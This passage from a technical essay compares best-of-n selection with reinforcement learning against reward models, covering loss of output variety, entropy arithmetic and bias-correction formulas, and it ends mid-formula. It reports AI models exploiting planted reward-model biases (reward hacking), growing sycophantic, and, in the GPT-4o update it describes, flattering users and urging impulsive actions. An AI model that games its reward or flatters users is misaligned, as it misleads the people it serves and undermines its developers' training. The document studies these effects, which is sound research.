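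The second meaning is plausible for some older reward models. On WebGPT, the estimated shift at n = 64 is 1.7 standard deviations, far larger than the formatting shift inferred from the bold-text run. For the newer models in the table, the estimated shift is at most about 0.3, and for AllenAI-Llama-8B it is slightly negative. The order in which reinforcement learning finds biases is a separate question, because training can produce responses that the base policy almost never would.

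Length may simply be the first change people notice. A program can count words exactly, while measuring agreement takes a person or an AI judge, whose mistakes can obscure a small change. The size of the change also matters. For Skywork-Llama-8B at n = 4, length rises by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations and agreement falls by an estimated 2 percentage points or so. Detecting the change in length 80 percent of the time would take about 400 prompts, even with one selected response per prompt, compared with about 6,000 for the change in agreement, even with a perfect judge.

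## Loss of variety among selected responses

When selection makes a trait very common, it also makes the selected responses more alike. This is visible only when comparing many responses, whether to the same prompt or to different ones. The loss of variety is uneven, so with a large pool, the selected responses can differ in almost every sentence and still nearly all follow the same template.

### Kinds of variety

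*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) defines diversity as the average dissimilarity between two independent responses to the same prompt. For best-of-n, this means running the procedure twice, with a fresh pool each time, and comparing the two winners. We can call this within-prompt variety. Across-prompt variety is how much answers to different prompts differ from each other. Those answers usually differ in topic but may have the same style.

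In both cases, responses can differ in wording, meaning or layout. For example, two replies to a request for dinner ideas might recommend the same lentil soup in different words. They might instead recommend different dishes, such as a soup and a curry, but both use a list with bold headings and a cheerful closing line.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) states that best-of-n by definition reduces the variety among a prompt's candidates. This seems mistaken, because the candidates are ordinary samples drawn before selection. Selection can, however, reduce the variety among the winners of repeated runs.

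### Why wording survives and templates spread

Entropy measures variety in nats, the same unit as the KL divergence. A choice among N equally likely options has an entropy of log N. If a response has 300 tokens and each adds 0.5 nats on average, its entropy is 150 nats, as much as a choice among e¹⁵⁰ equally likely texts.

Call −log of a response's probability under the base policy its surprise. The definitions of entropy and KL divergence then give

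entropy of selected responses = their average surprise − KL divergence

At n = 1,000, the KL divergence is about 5.9 nats. If winners have the same average log-probability under the base model as ordinary responses, selection lowers the entropy from 150 nats to about 144. Two winners will still almost never match word for word.

The choice of whether to use a template has far less entropy to lose, only 0.5 nats if 20 percent of samples use it. Making every response use it takes a KL divergence of at least log 5, or 1.6 nats, and best-of-64 already reaches 3.2 nats. The table uses the top-heavy trait from earlier, which appears in n/(n + 4) of selected responses.

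| n | Selected responses with the template | Two answers both have it | Only one of the two has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 32% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 16 | 80% | 64% | 32% |
| 64 | 94% | 89% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The last column shows that layout variety rises before it falls. At n = 4, half of the winners use the template, which is the most even mix possible. Selection from a small pool can therefore increase variety by making an uncommon layout more common.

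If the template is equally common and equally favored on every prompt, the same percentages apply across prompts. A reader would then see the same arrangement in a travel plan, a cover letter and an explanation of photosynthesis.

Selection can settle a few features of a response in this way, but not hundreds of them. Suppose that several independent features each have a favored option that appears in 20 percent of samples. For three given features, a pool of 1,000 samples almost always contains a response with all three favored options. The chance of finding a response with every favored option falls to 27 percent for five features and about 0.01 percent for ten. Selection therefore makes layout uniform much more easily than wording, because layout involves a few big choices and wording involves hundreds of small ones.

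Selection can narrow meaning nearly as easily as it narrows layout. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A language model then labeled what each response compared time to. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river. The choice of metaphor has an entropy of about 0.6 nats, roughly the same as the choice of template. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so the choice of idea usually has more entropy than this, though probably much less than the choice of wording.

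### The single highest-scoring response

Best-of-n tends toward a single output as n grows if the set of possible responses is finite, the scorer always gives the same response the same score, and one response scores higher than all the others. A large enough pool almost certainly contains that response, so best-of-n selects it.

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response no matter how small its lead. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives an example with three answers. People slightly prefer the first to the second and strongly dislike the third. A model that matched these preferences would give the two good answers about equally often, while one that only maximizes reward would always give the slight favorite. Suppose the base policy produces each good answer 45 percent of the time and the bad one 10 percent. Best-of-n then returns the slight favorite 91 percent of the time at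 n = 4 and 99.99 percent at n = 16. The bad answer is already almost gone at n = 4, so increasing n further mostly removes the other good answer.

For long responses, no practical number of samples reaches this limit. If the best possible essay has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, a program would need about e¹⁰⁰ samples to have a good chance of drawing it. In practice, the variety among winners depends on how varied the responses near the top of the ranking are. At n = 1,000, 95 percent of winners come from the top 0.3 percent of the base policy's responses to the prompt, so the winners will use many different ideas if those responses do.

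When a program picks at random among tied responses, such as all those that pass a test, it selects them in their original proportions, however large the pool. A scorer that only separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones therefore removes less variety than one that also ranks the acceptable ones.

### Supervised, best-of-n and RL-trained models

The main comparison comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with PPO against a reward model. They also ran best-of-16 on the supervised model. They used three measures of variety:

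- For wording, they counted distinct sequences of one to five words and adjusted for length.
- For meaning, they used Sentence-BERT, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and subtracted the average similarity of these lists from 1.
- For logic, another model checked whether sentences from different outputs contradicted or implied one another. More contradictions gave a higher score.

For within-prompt variety they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. For across-prompt variety they took one summary of each post.

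Within prompts, the RL-trained model was much less varied than the supervised one in wording and meaning. Across prompts, the gap was much smaller, and best-of-16's variety was similar to or slightly higher than the supervised model's on both measures. The logic measure showed no meaningful difference. The researchers repeated the experiment with OPT, another model family. The table gives the results for the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters.

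| Measure | Within prompts, supervised | Within prompts, RL | Across prompts, supervised | Across prompts, best-of-n | Across prompts, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Kirk and colleagues measured best-of-n only across prompts, so it has no within-prompt column, and their results do not show whether repeated best-of-16 runs on one post return similar summaries. The entropy argument suggests that the wording would stay varied, since the KL divergence at n = 16 is only 1.8 nats.

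The across-prompt results are also weak evidence that selection is harmless. Summaries of 500 different posts differ in wording and meaning even if they share a style, and none of the three measures captures layout. In early tests on general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful differences in variety between models, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

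The watermarking paper reports an even milder test, on a Llama model with two kinds of watermark (a hidden statistical signal that identifies machine-written text). With best-of-2, the ratio of distinct words to total words across all outputs rose from 0.100 to 0.103 with one watermark and from 0.103 to 0.106 with the other. But best-of-2 has a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats, so these results are very weak evidence about large pools. There seem to be no published measurements of within-prompt variety at n = 64 or above.

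### Training on the best of 100

In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence on stronger selection. For each of 5,000 story titles, they drew 100 lists of five keywords from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored each list with the reward model ArmoRM. They trained one copy of the model to imitate the top-scoring list and another, using DPO, to prefer the top-scoring list to the lowest-scoring one.

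They also tested their own method, DivPO, which gives up some reward for variety. It first keeps the lists whose scores are within a chosen percentage of the full score range from the top. It then prefers the most unusual of these over the most ordinary of the low-scoring lists.

The original Llama model wrote one-paragraph stories from each trained model's keyword lists, 16 for each title, to show how the keywords affected full stories.

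| Source of the keywords | Distinct words in the stories | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| Trained on the best of 100 | 704 | 0.163 |
| DPO, best against worst | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, within 10% of the top | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, within 30% of the top | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, within 50% of the top | 921 | 0.153 |

Training on the best of 100 reduced the number of distinct words by 8 percent. The same untrained model wrote all the stories, so the loss must have come from the five keywords. This fits the idea that selection narrows a few central choices, which then shape the rest of the text.

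It is less clear how much of the loss came from selection. Training a model on its own outputs may reduce variety even when nobody ranks them, and a model trained on randomly chosen lists would have separated the two effects. The quality scores also come from the reward model used for selection, so they can't show whether readers would find the stories better.

For full stories, no version of DivPO in these results had both a higher score and more distinct words than the original model. For the keyword lists alone, the 30 percent version improved both. A similar rule could work at inference by returning a random response, or the most unusual one, from those that score nearly as high as the winner.

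### Equally good answers with unequal scores

Selection reduces variety most needlessly when a reward model ranks answers that people consider equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this with open-ended prompts from real users. They collected 15 responses to each of 50 prompts, had 25 people rate each response from 1 to 5, and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models and several AI judges.

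The scores matched human ratings less closely when responses were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. Pairwise comparisons gave the same result. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally.

Part of this drop is a statistical effect that any imperfect scorer would show. The true differences between responses of similar quality are smaller, so errors of the same size lower the correlation more. Averages of 25 ratings are also less precise when the raters disagree. The study therefore doesn't show that reward models are unusually bad at these comparisons.

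A reward model's errors matter for best-of-n because a large pool often has several leading candidates of nearly equal quality, and the errors can determine which one is selected. The model's arbitrary biases are the same on every run, so it keeps selecting the same kind of answer. If a different person picked the winner each time, their arbitrary preferences would differ and the winners would stay varied.

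These preferences may also favor familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, modeled the reward as

reward = true quality + α · log(probability under a pretrained model) + noise

A positive α means that people rate a response higher when its text is more predictable. The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

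However, when two responses are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer or more complete, and raters would be right to call it more helpful. The estimate therefore probably mixes a preference for familiar text with a preference for good writing. It also describes human ratings, not a reward model's scores, although most of the reward models in an earlier test favored common words.

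If reward models do learn this preference, best-of-n loses more variety than the KL divergence alone accounts for, because the winners are less surprising than ordinary responses and both terms of the entropy formula reduce variety. In the metaphor example, suppose 85 percent of a base policy's responses compare time to a river, and the reward model scores all of these above the rest. Other metaphors would fall from 15 percent of selected responses to 2 percent at n = 2 and 0.05 percent at n = 4.

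A more varied pool helps only if the scorer preserves some of that variety. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a model for several responses along with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response directly. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety. But a reward model that favors familiar text could still pick the most familiar response from the wider pool.

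### When one good answer is enough

Many tasks have only one good answer, so losing variety does no harm there. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* by sorting tasks into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. For "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", no variation is useful. When asked how many divisors 196 has, a model should always give the same answer, though its method may vary. For a riddle, they count differences in creative elements such as tone or theme, but not mere changes of vocabulary.

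In one study, 11 people judged whether 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses were meaningfully different. Verdicts from AI judges given the task category correlated with the majority opinion at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a general measure of similarity in meaning and 0.63 for a measure of vocabulary. The study was small, but it suggests that counting distinct words can exaggerate the loss of variety on some tasks and miss it on others.

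General similarity measures can also give high scores to responses with different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined its evidence, they found that 20 to 32 percent of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas exceeded this threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so there may still be real convergence, but less than the raw scores suggest.

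For tasks with one right answer, the objection is convincing as long as the scorer favors that answer. Any variety left among the selected responses is then a source of error. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) notes that the final answer of best-of-n is random, and uses resampling to find the answer that wins most often. If the scorer favors a wrong answer, though, less variety makes best-of-n repeat the same mistake more consistently.

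Variety in the sample pool is useful even when the selected responses don't need to vary, because drawing the same wrong solution twice wastes a sample. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that, with a large sampling budget, a model trained to keep its solutions more varied matched the best-of-n accuracy of a DPO-trained model with 25 to 35 percent less computation.

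The objection also holds for a single user who wants one good poem and doesn't care what other people receive. It is much weaker when many people use the same system, or when the outputs together form a dataset.

### Creative work, opinions and training data

In creative work, each user can benefit while the group's results become more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but their ideas were more similar as a group because the model gave different people similar suggestions. The experiment did not isolate the effect of best-of-n. Selection with a shared reward model could plausibly increase this similarity, since every user's selected response would reflect the same preferences.

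Sometimes the goal is to reproduce a distribution of opinions, as when researchers use a language model to simulate survey respondents. Best-of-n is unsuitable for this. If 60 percent of sampled answers choose one option and the reward model scores that option even slightly higher than the others, 97 percent of the selected answers choose it at n = 4.

The base policy's responses may already lack variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when the answers should have been spread evenly over several options, more than 94 percent of calls gave the same one. Selection with a fixed scorer can only replace one dominant answer with another, not restore the missing spread. When a single user asks for advice, one answer that sets out several views may be enough.

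Loss of variety is probably most serious when the selected responses are used as training data, because it can build up over repeated rounds. Suppose a model learns to imitate its own best-of-n responses perfectly, and the developer then repeats the procedure with the same reward model. After one round, a response falls at or below the original model's reward quantile u with probability uⁿ. After the second, the probability is (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²). Thus t rounds of best-of-n have the same effect as one round of best-of-nᵗ.

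Three rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-64 and raise the template's share from 20 to 94 percent. Five rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to best-of-100,000 but need only 50 samples per prompt. Each further round of best-of-10 adds about 2.3 nats of KL divergence, so variety in wording can be lost if the process continues long enough. These figures describe an extreme case, because real training is imperfect and developers usually change the data and the reward model between rounds.

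*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a similar result for repeated retraining on selected samples. If the original model has some chance of producing a response with the highest possible reward, the process converges to a model that produces only responses with that reward. These responses keep their original proportions relative to one another.

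Fresh data can slow the loss of variety. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) studied repeated retraining more generally. In that study, a model trained only on its own output had collapsed to a single output by generation 39. Adding enough new real data in each generation slowed the decline but did not stop it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting reward signals so that no single preference shapes every round.

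## How selection differs from reinforcement learning

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can use the same reward model, and both make high-scoring responses more common. Best-of-n chooses among finished responses, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that it writes high-scoring ones. Training can therefore push a trait well beyond anything in the original sample pool, and can spread it to prompts where it doesn't raise the score.

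### Rank and size of the score

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a set of training prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as PPO adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, so the goal is to maximize

average reward − (1/β) · KL divergence

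A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. The ideal solution multiplies each response's probability by

e^(βr) / Z

where r is the response's score and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's responses. Best-of-n multiplies it by n·Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the response's reward quantile.

The best-of-n weight depends only on rank. As *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out, any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the result the same. The ideal RL solution also depends on how far apart the scores are, so doubling every score affects it as much as doubling β would.

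Suppose the base policy gives five answers equally often, with scores from 0 to 4. With n = 4 and β = 0.9, both methods return the best answer about 60 percent of the time. The last column shows the RL solution when the best answer scores 10 instead of 4.

| Score | Best-of-4 | RL | RL, if the best answer scores 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 9.9% | 0.07% |
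| 3 | 28.0% | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 (or 10) | 59.0% | 60.0% | 99.7% |

The outlier has no effect on best-of-4, because best-of-4 already returned the top answer whenever the pool contained it. But the RL solution almost stops giving the other four answers. This is desirable if the top answer really is that much better, but harmful if the reward model has made a large mistake.

Rare responses with very high scores can also determine which traits grow under RL. In the earlier example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, 20 percent of responses have a trait and score 1, while a few rare responses without it score 10. Best-of-16 still selects a response with the trait 86 percent of the time. Under the ideal RL solution, the trait's share is 0.3 percent at β = 1 and doesn't exceed 23 percent at any β.

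Shapira and colleagues give a covariance identity for this case too:

change in the mean of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

If the trait and the reward are jointly normal, reinforcement learning changes the trait's average by β·σᵣ·ρ·σ, where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the reward. Best-of-n changes it by m(n)·ρ·σ. Both formulas contain the factor ρσ, so traits that come in degrees grow in the same proportions under either method. Setting β to 1/σᵣ shifts them about as much as best-of-4 does. In theory, the two methods therefore differ mainly in how they treat unusual scores and rare responses.

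### What training can do that selection cannot

Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, because n·Uⁿ⁻¹ is at most n. RL training has no such limit, although the ideal RL solution can't produce a response that the base policy gives zero probability. This excludes little, because language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

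Reinforcement learning also has to sample a response before it can reward it, but it can reach very rare responses because it builds on its own earlier changes. If a template has four elements (an opening compliment, bold headings, a table and a closing offer of help) and each appears independently in 3 percent of responses, all four appear together in about one response in 1.2 million. A best-of-n pool of 1,000 will almost certainly contain a response with two of the elements, but has only about a 10 percent chance of containing one with three or more.

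If the reward model favors each element separately, training can make each one more common even if no sample contains the whole four-element template. Once each element appears in half of the responses, all four appear together in 6 percent of them, and training can reward the combination directly. The same process can extend traits that come in degrees, such as length. After training has made responses somewhat longer, some of the next samples are longer still.

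Training also carries habits from one prompt to another, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns to use bold headings in technical answers, it may start using them in condolence letters, even if the reward model would score a plain letter higher. Best-of-n scores each prompt's responses separately, so the scores on one prompt don't affect which response is selected on another. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a Llama model on responses that exploited some reward-model biases. They found that this also made the model exploit biases left out of the DPO training, although earlier training documents had described those biases.

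Selection is also easier to undo. As Lambert stresses, best-of-n does not modify the underlying model, so setting n to 1 restores its original behavior. Undoing a trait learned in training means going back to earlier weights or training again.

### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

Gao and colleagues ran PPO against the same kind of proxy reward models they used for best-of-n. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence for the same gain in gold reward. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. Each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

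With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward under PPO followed

R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. (The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.) The gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. Measured this way, PPO is slower both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize.

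KL divergence counts every change in the output, including changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose a model chooses equally often between "big" and "large", and training happens to make it always write "large". That adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for each such choice. Ten of these choices in a response add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 adds in total, without changing the reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a lot while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods.

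PPO must have made many changes that the reward didn't require, because the exponential weighting can't explain its high KL divergence. By definition, no policy at the same KL divergence has a higher average proxy reward than the ideal RL solution. If scores are Gaussian, the ideal solution matches the average reward of best-of-64 at a KL divergence of 2.7 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty to discourage unnecessary changes. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

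The average proxy reward is a better common scale because both methods are designed to raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards, so it needed a higher proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but its gold score reached a higher peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar result with human judges. When PPO and best-of-n had the same average reward, labelers rated their summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved farther from the supervised model.

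A fair comparison of traits would use an n for selection and a stage of reinforcement learning that give equal average reward, then measure length, formatting and agreement in both sets of responses. None of the following comparisons does this, so some of the differences may arise because one method optimized the reward more strongly.

### Length, formatting and agreement

In the earlier experiments on length and bold text, PPO changed both traits more than best-of-n could have with a pool of ordinary size. Gao and colleagues also mention that optimized policies in other experiments gave very long answers when short ones would have been better.

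Online DPO falls between selection and PPO. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks a better and a worse one, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Each round thus includes a small best-of-n selection, and its effects carry over because the updated model writes the next set of responses. Zhang and colleagues found that online DPO, like best-of-n, exploited the formatting biases they had planted in reward models.

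Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can push sycophancy in opposite directions. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model for their best-of-n runs and also tracked sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n, up to n = 32 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Helpful-only Claude 1.3 | Claude 2 before RL |
| Feedback sycophancy | Rose | Rose |
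| Mimicry of users' mistakes | Fell | Rose |

The different starting models may explain the result for mimicry. If one model usually corrects a wrong attribution clumsily and the other does it well, the same reward model could favor correction in only one of them. Claude 2 may also have learned to go along with users on other training prompts and applied that habit to questions about poems. Distinguishing these explanations would require running both methods from the same starting model.

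Some sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it during reinforcement learning, but the sycophancy remained. This is reasonable evidence against a strong penalty, but it doesn't show that the reward model favored sycophancy on most prompts.

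Shapira and colleagues compared a supervised Llama 3 model with a public version trained further with PPO and found the PPO version more sycophantic. This is a little surprising, because the reward tilt favored agreement on only about 30 to 40 percent of prompts. A few large tilts could have outweighed many small ones in training, or agreement could have spread from some prompts to others. The PPO version may also have learned from a different reward model than the one used to measure the tilts, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

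### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of a trait growing too much in training is sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

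OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable responses. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

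This explanation fits what we know about selection. When a score adds up several preferences, reducing the weight of one can reverse the direction in which a trait moves, even if the preferences themselves stay the same. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

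The company's tests also missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy specifically. User approval was a poor check because training had rewarded approval.

The effect was also widespread partly because it was in the model's weights. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update changed how the model answered all kinds of questions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, then restored the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

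### When training finds a bias

A reward model can have a bias for a long time before training exploits it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases. One AI judge scored each response for quality, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular layout.

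The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with one bias per run. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses passed a threshold. They also measured how often each feature coincided with success in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

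| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, exploitation started earlier for features that coincided more often with success. One likely reason is that such a feature benefits from the quality of the responses it appears in as well as from its own bonus. The total reward tilt is 0.5 plus the difference in quality between responses with and without the feature. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, which cancelled part of its bonus.

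Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, a feature that is rare at the start would also take longer to spread, whether or not it coincides with success. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity is why two other runs, with blessings on instructions and layout on health questions, never led to exploitation. They repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and found the same relationship, so it doesn't depend on one particular bonus.

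Once exploitation had started, it usually spread fast. The spread may look sudden even if the underlying growth is steady. If each training step multiplies the odds of a feature by the same factor, the feature takes as long to go from 0.1 to 1 percent of responses as from 9 to 50 percent. Someone reading a few dozen responses would probably notice only the second increase.

The planted layout spread more slowly than the other features. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the others. A larger bonus didn't help much, as the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of responses at every bonus tested. So both the strength of the reward and the model's ability to produce a trait can limit the trait's growth.

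Best-of-n has no comparable delay. If the pool contains a feature that the scorer favors, that feature can start to become more common at n = 2. Running best-of-n on the starting model with the reward intended for training could therefore help developers spot common biases early. But it would reveal little about a feature that is almost absent from the starting model and may emerge hundreds of steps into training.

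### Does best-of-n predict the result of training?

Testing a reward model with best-of-n takes little compute, but it only roughly predicts the outcome of training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tested reward models by choosing the best of 16 responses from a 13-billion-parameter model. Larger reward models and more training data improved the selected responses, but led to surprisingly small gains when the reward models were used for PPO.

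Malik and colleagues found a similar plateau in their 17 PPO comparisons, which started from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but all the reward models that scored between about 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2 led to similar final results, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Best-of-16 performance, by contrast, kept tracking the reward model's score.

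PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than PPO used. In these cases, some of the reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores often failed to improve the policy at all, although they still worked well for best-of-n. The researchers also reported only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any overoptimization later in training.

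Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why a reward model can be good for selection but bad for training. If it ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, best-of-n will always return the best response in the pool. In training, however, the differences in score are too small to give the algorithm a clear direction.

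The training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can train a better policy in the same time than a more accurate one. The spread also depends on the policy, since a reward model may separate one model's responses well and another's barely at all. This might explain some of the failures with mismatched starting models, although Malik and colleagues did not test it.

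The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it. In some experiments, training on a proxy reward worked better than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores were more spread out. The advantage is faster improvement, so it may not last if training continues long enough for the proxy's errors to matter.

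Reward models that perform similarly in best-of-n can also produce different results when used for training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tested three reward models trained on the same response pairs, each judged by several people. The first learned from the share of people who preferred each response, the second learned from the majority's choice alone, and the third estimated an uncertainty along with each score. The three performed similarly in best-of-n on 500 prompts, but under PPO, the second and third soon led to falling gold scores.

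The reward model trained on majority choices treats a narrow majority like a unanimous vote, which gave it larger gaps between scores. These gaps may partly explain its result, because PPO responds to their size and best-of-n ignores it. The policy had only 1 billion parameters and the gold score came from another reward model, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to human judges.

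Accuracy tests can still be useful for choosing a reward model for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 between its benchmark and people's preferences among the trained models. Simple accuracy measures predicted those preferences best. But these studies measured overall quality. Flattery, for example, might grow little in a best-of-n test and still increase much more after training.

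### Selecting from an RL-trained model

Developers often apply best-of-n to a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. The earlier formulas still apply, with the trained model as the base policy. If the same reward model guides both stages, both amplify its biases. In the jointly normal case the shifts add, so training with β = 1/σᵣ and then applying best-of-4 shifts a trait's average about as far as applying best-of-30 to the original model.

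In practice, training usually makes a model's responses to the same prompt more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to choose from. This may partly explain why formatting increased so little in the best-of-n experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through preference training.

Selection can also undo some effects of training if a separate reward model gives lower scores to responses with an unwanted trait and the pool still contains responses without it. This rarely works once training has made the trait nearly universal. If 99.9 percent of responses have the trait, a pool of 64 contains one without it only 6 percent of the time.

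The reward model may also be less accurate on the trained model's responses, because its training comparisons often come from an earlier model and reinforcement learning moves the responses away from those examples. For this reason, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) tested best-of-n with several policy models. Larger reward models generally selected better answers, but on GPQA's difficult science questions, a 9-billion-parameter reward model that scored individual reasoning steps brought almost no benefit and sometimes made the results worse. New comparisons collected from the trained model would be more relevant, but they too could reflect people's preference for agreement or polished formatting.

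## What happens when one bias is corrected

Developers can correct a reward model's score for a known bias without retraining the model. The correction also changes how strongly best-of-n selects for every trait that tends to occur with that bias. In published tests, some corrections improved the selected responses, some reversed the bias, and one lowered accuracy by several points.

### Three ways to correct a score

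The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for the trait:

r′ = r − λ·g

Here g is the amount of the trait in the response and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, so a response that is 1,000 characters longer loses one more point.

A fixed penalty assumes that every extra word inflates the score equally. Another method estimates the inflation from data and removes it:

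r′ = r − t(L)

L is the response's length, and t(L) is the typical score of responses of about that length across many prompts. The fitted curve can be steep for short responses and flat for long ones.

The third method changes the reward model's internal activations. Fein and colleagues recorded the reward model's internal state, just before its final layer, for verbose and concise versions of the same correct solutions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The correction removes the part of each state h that lies along p:

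h′ = h − α(p·h)p

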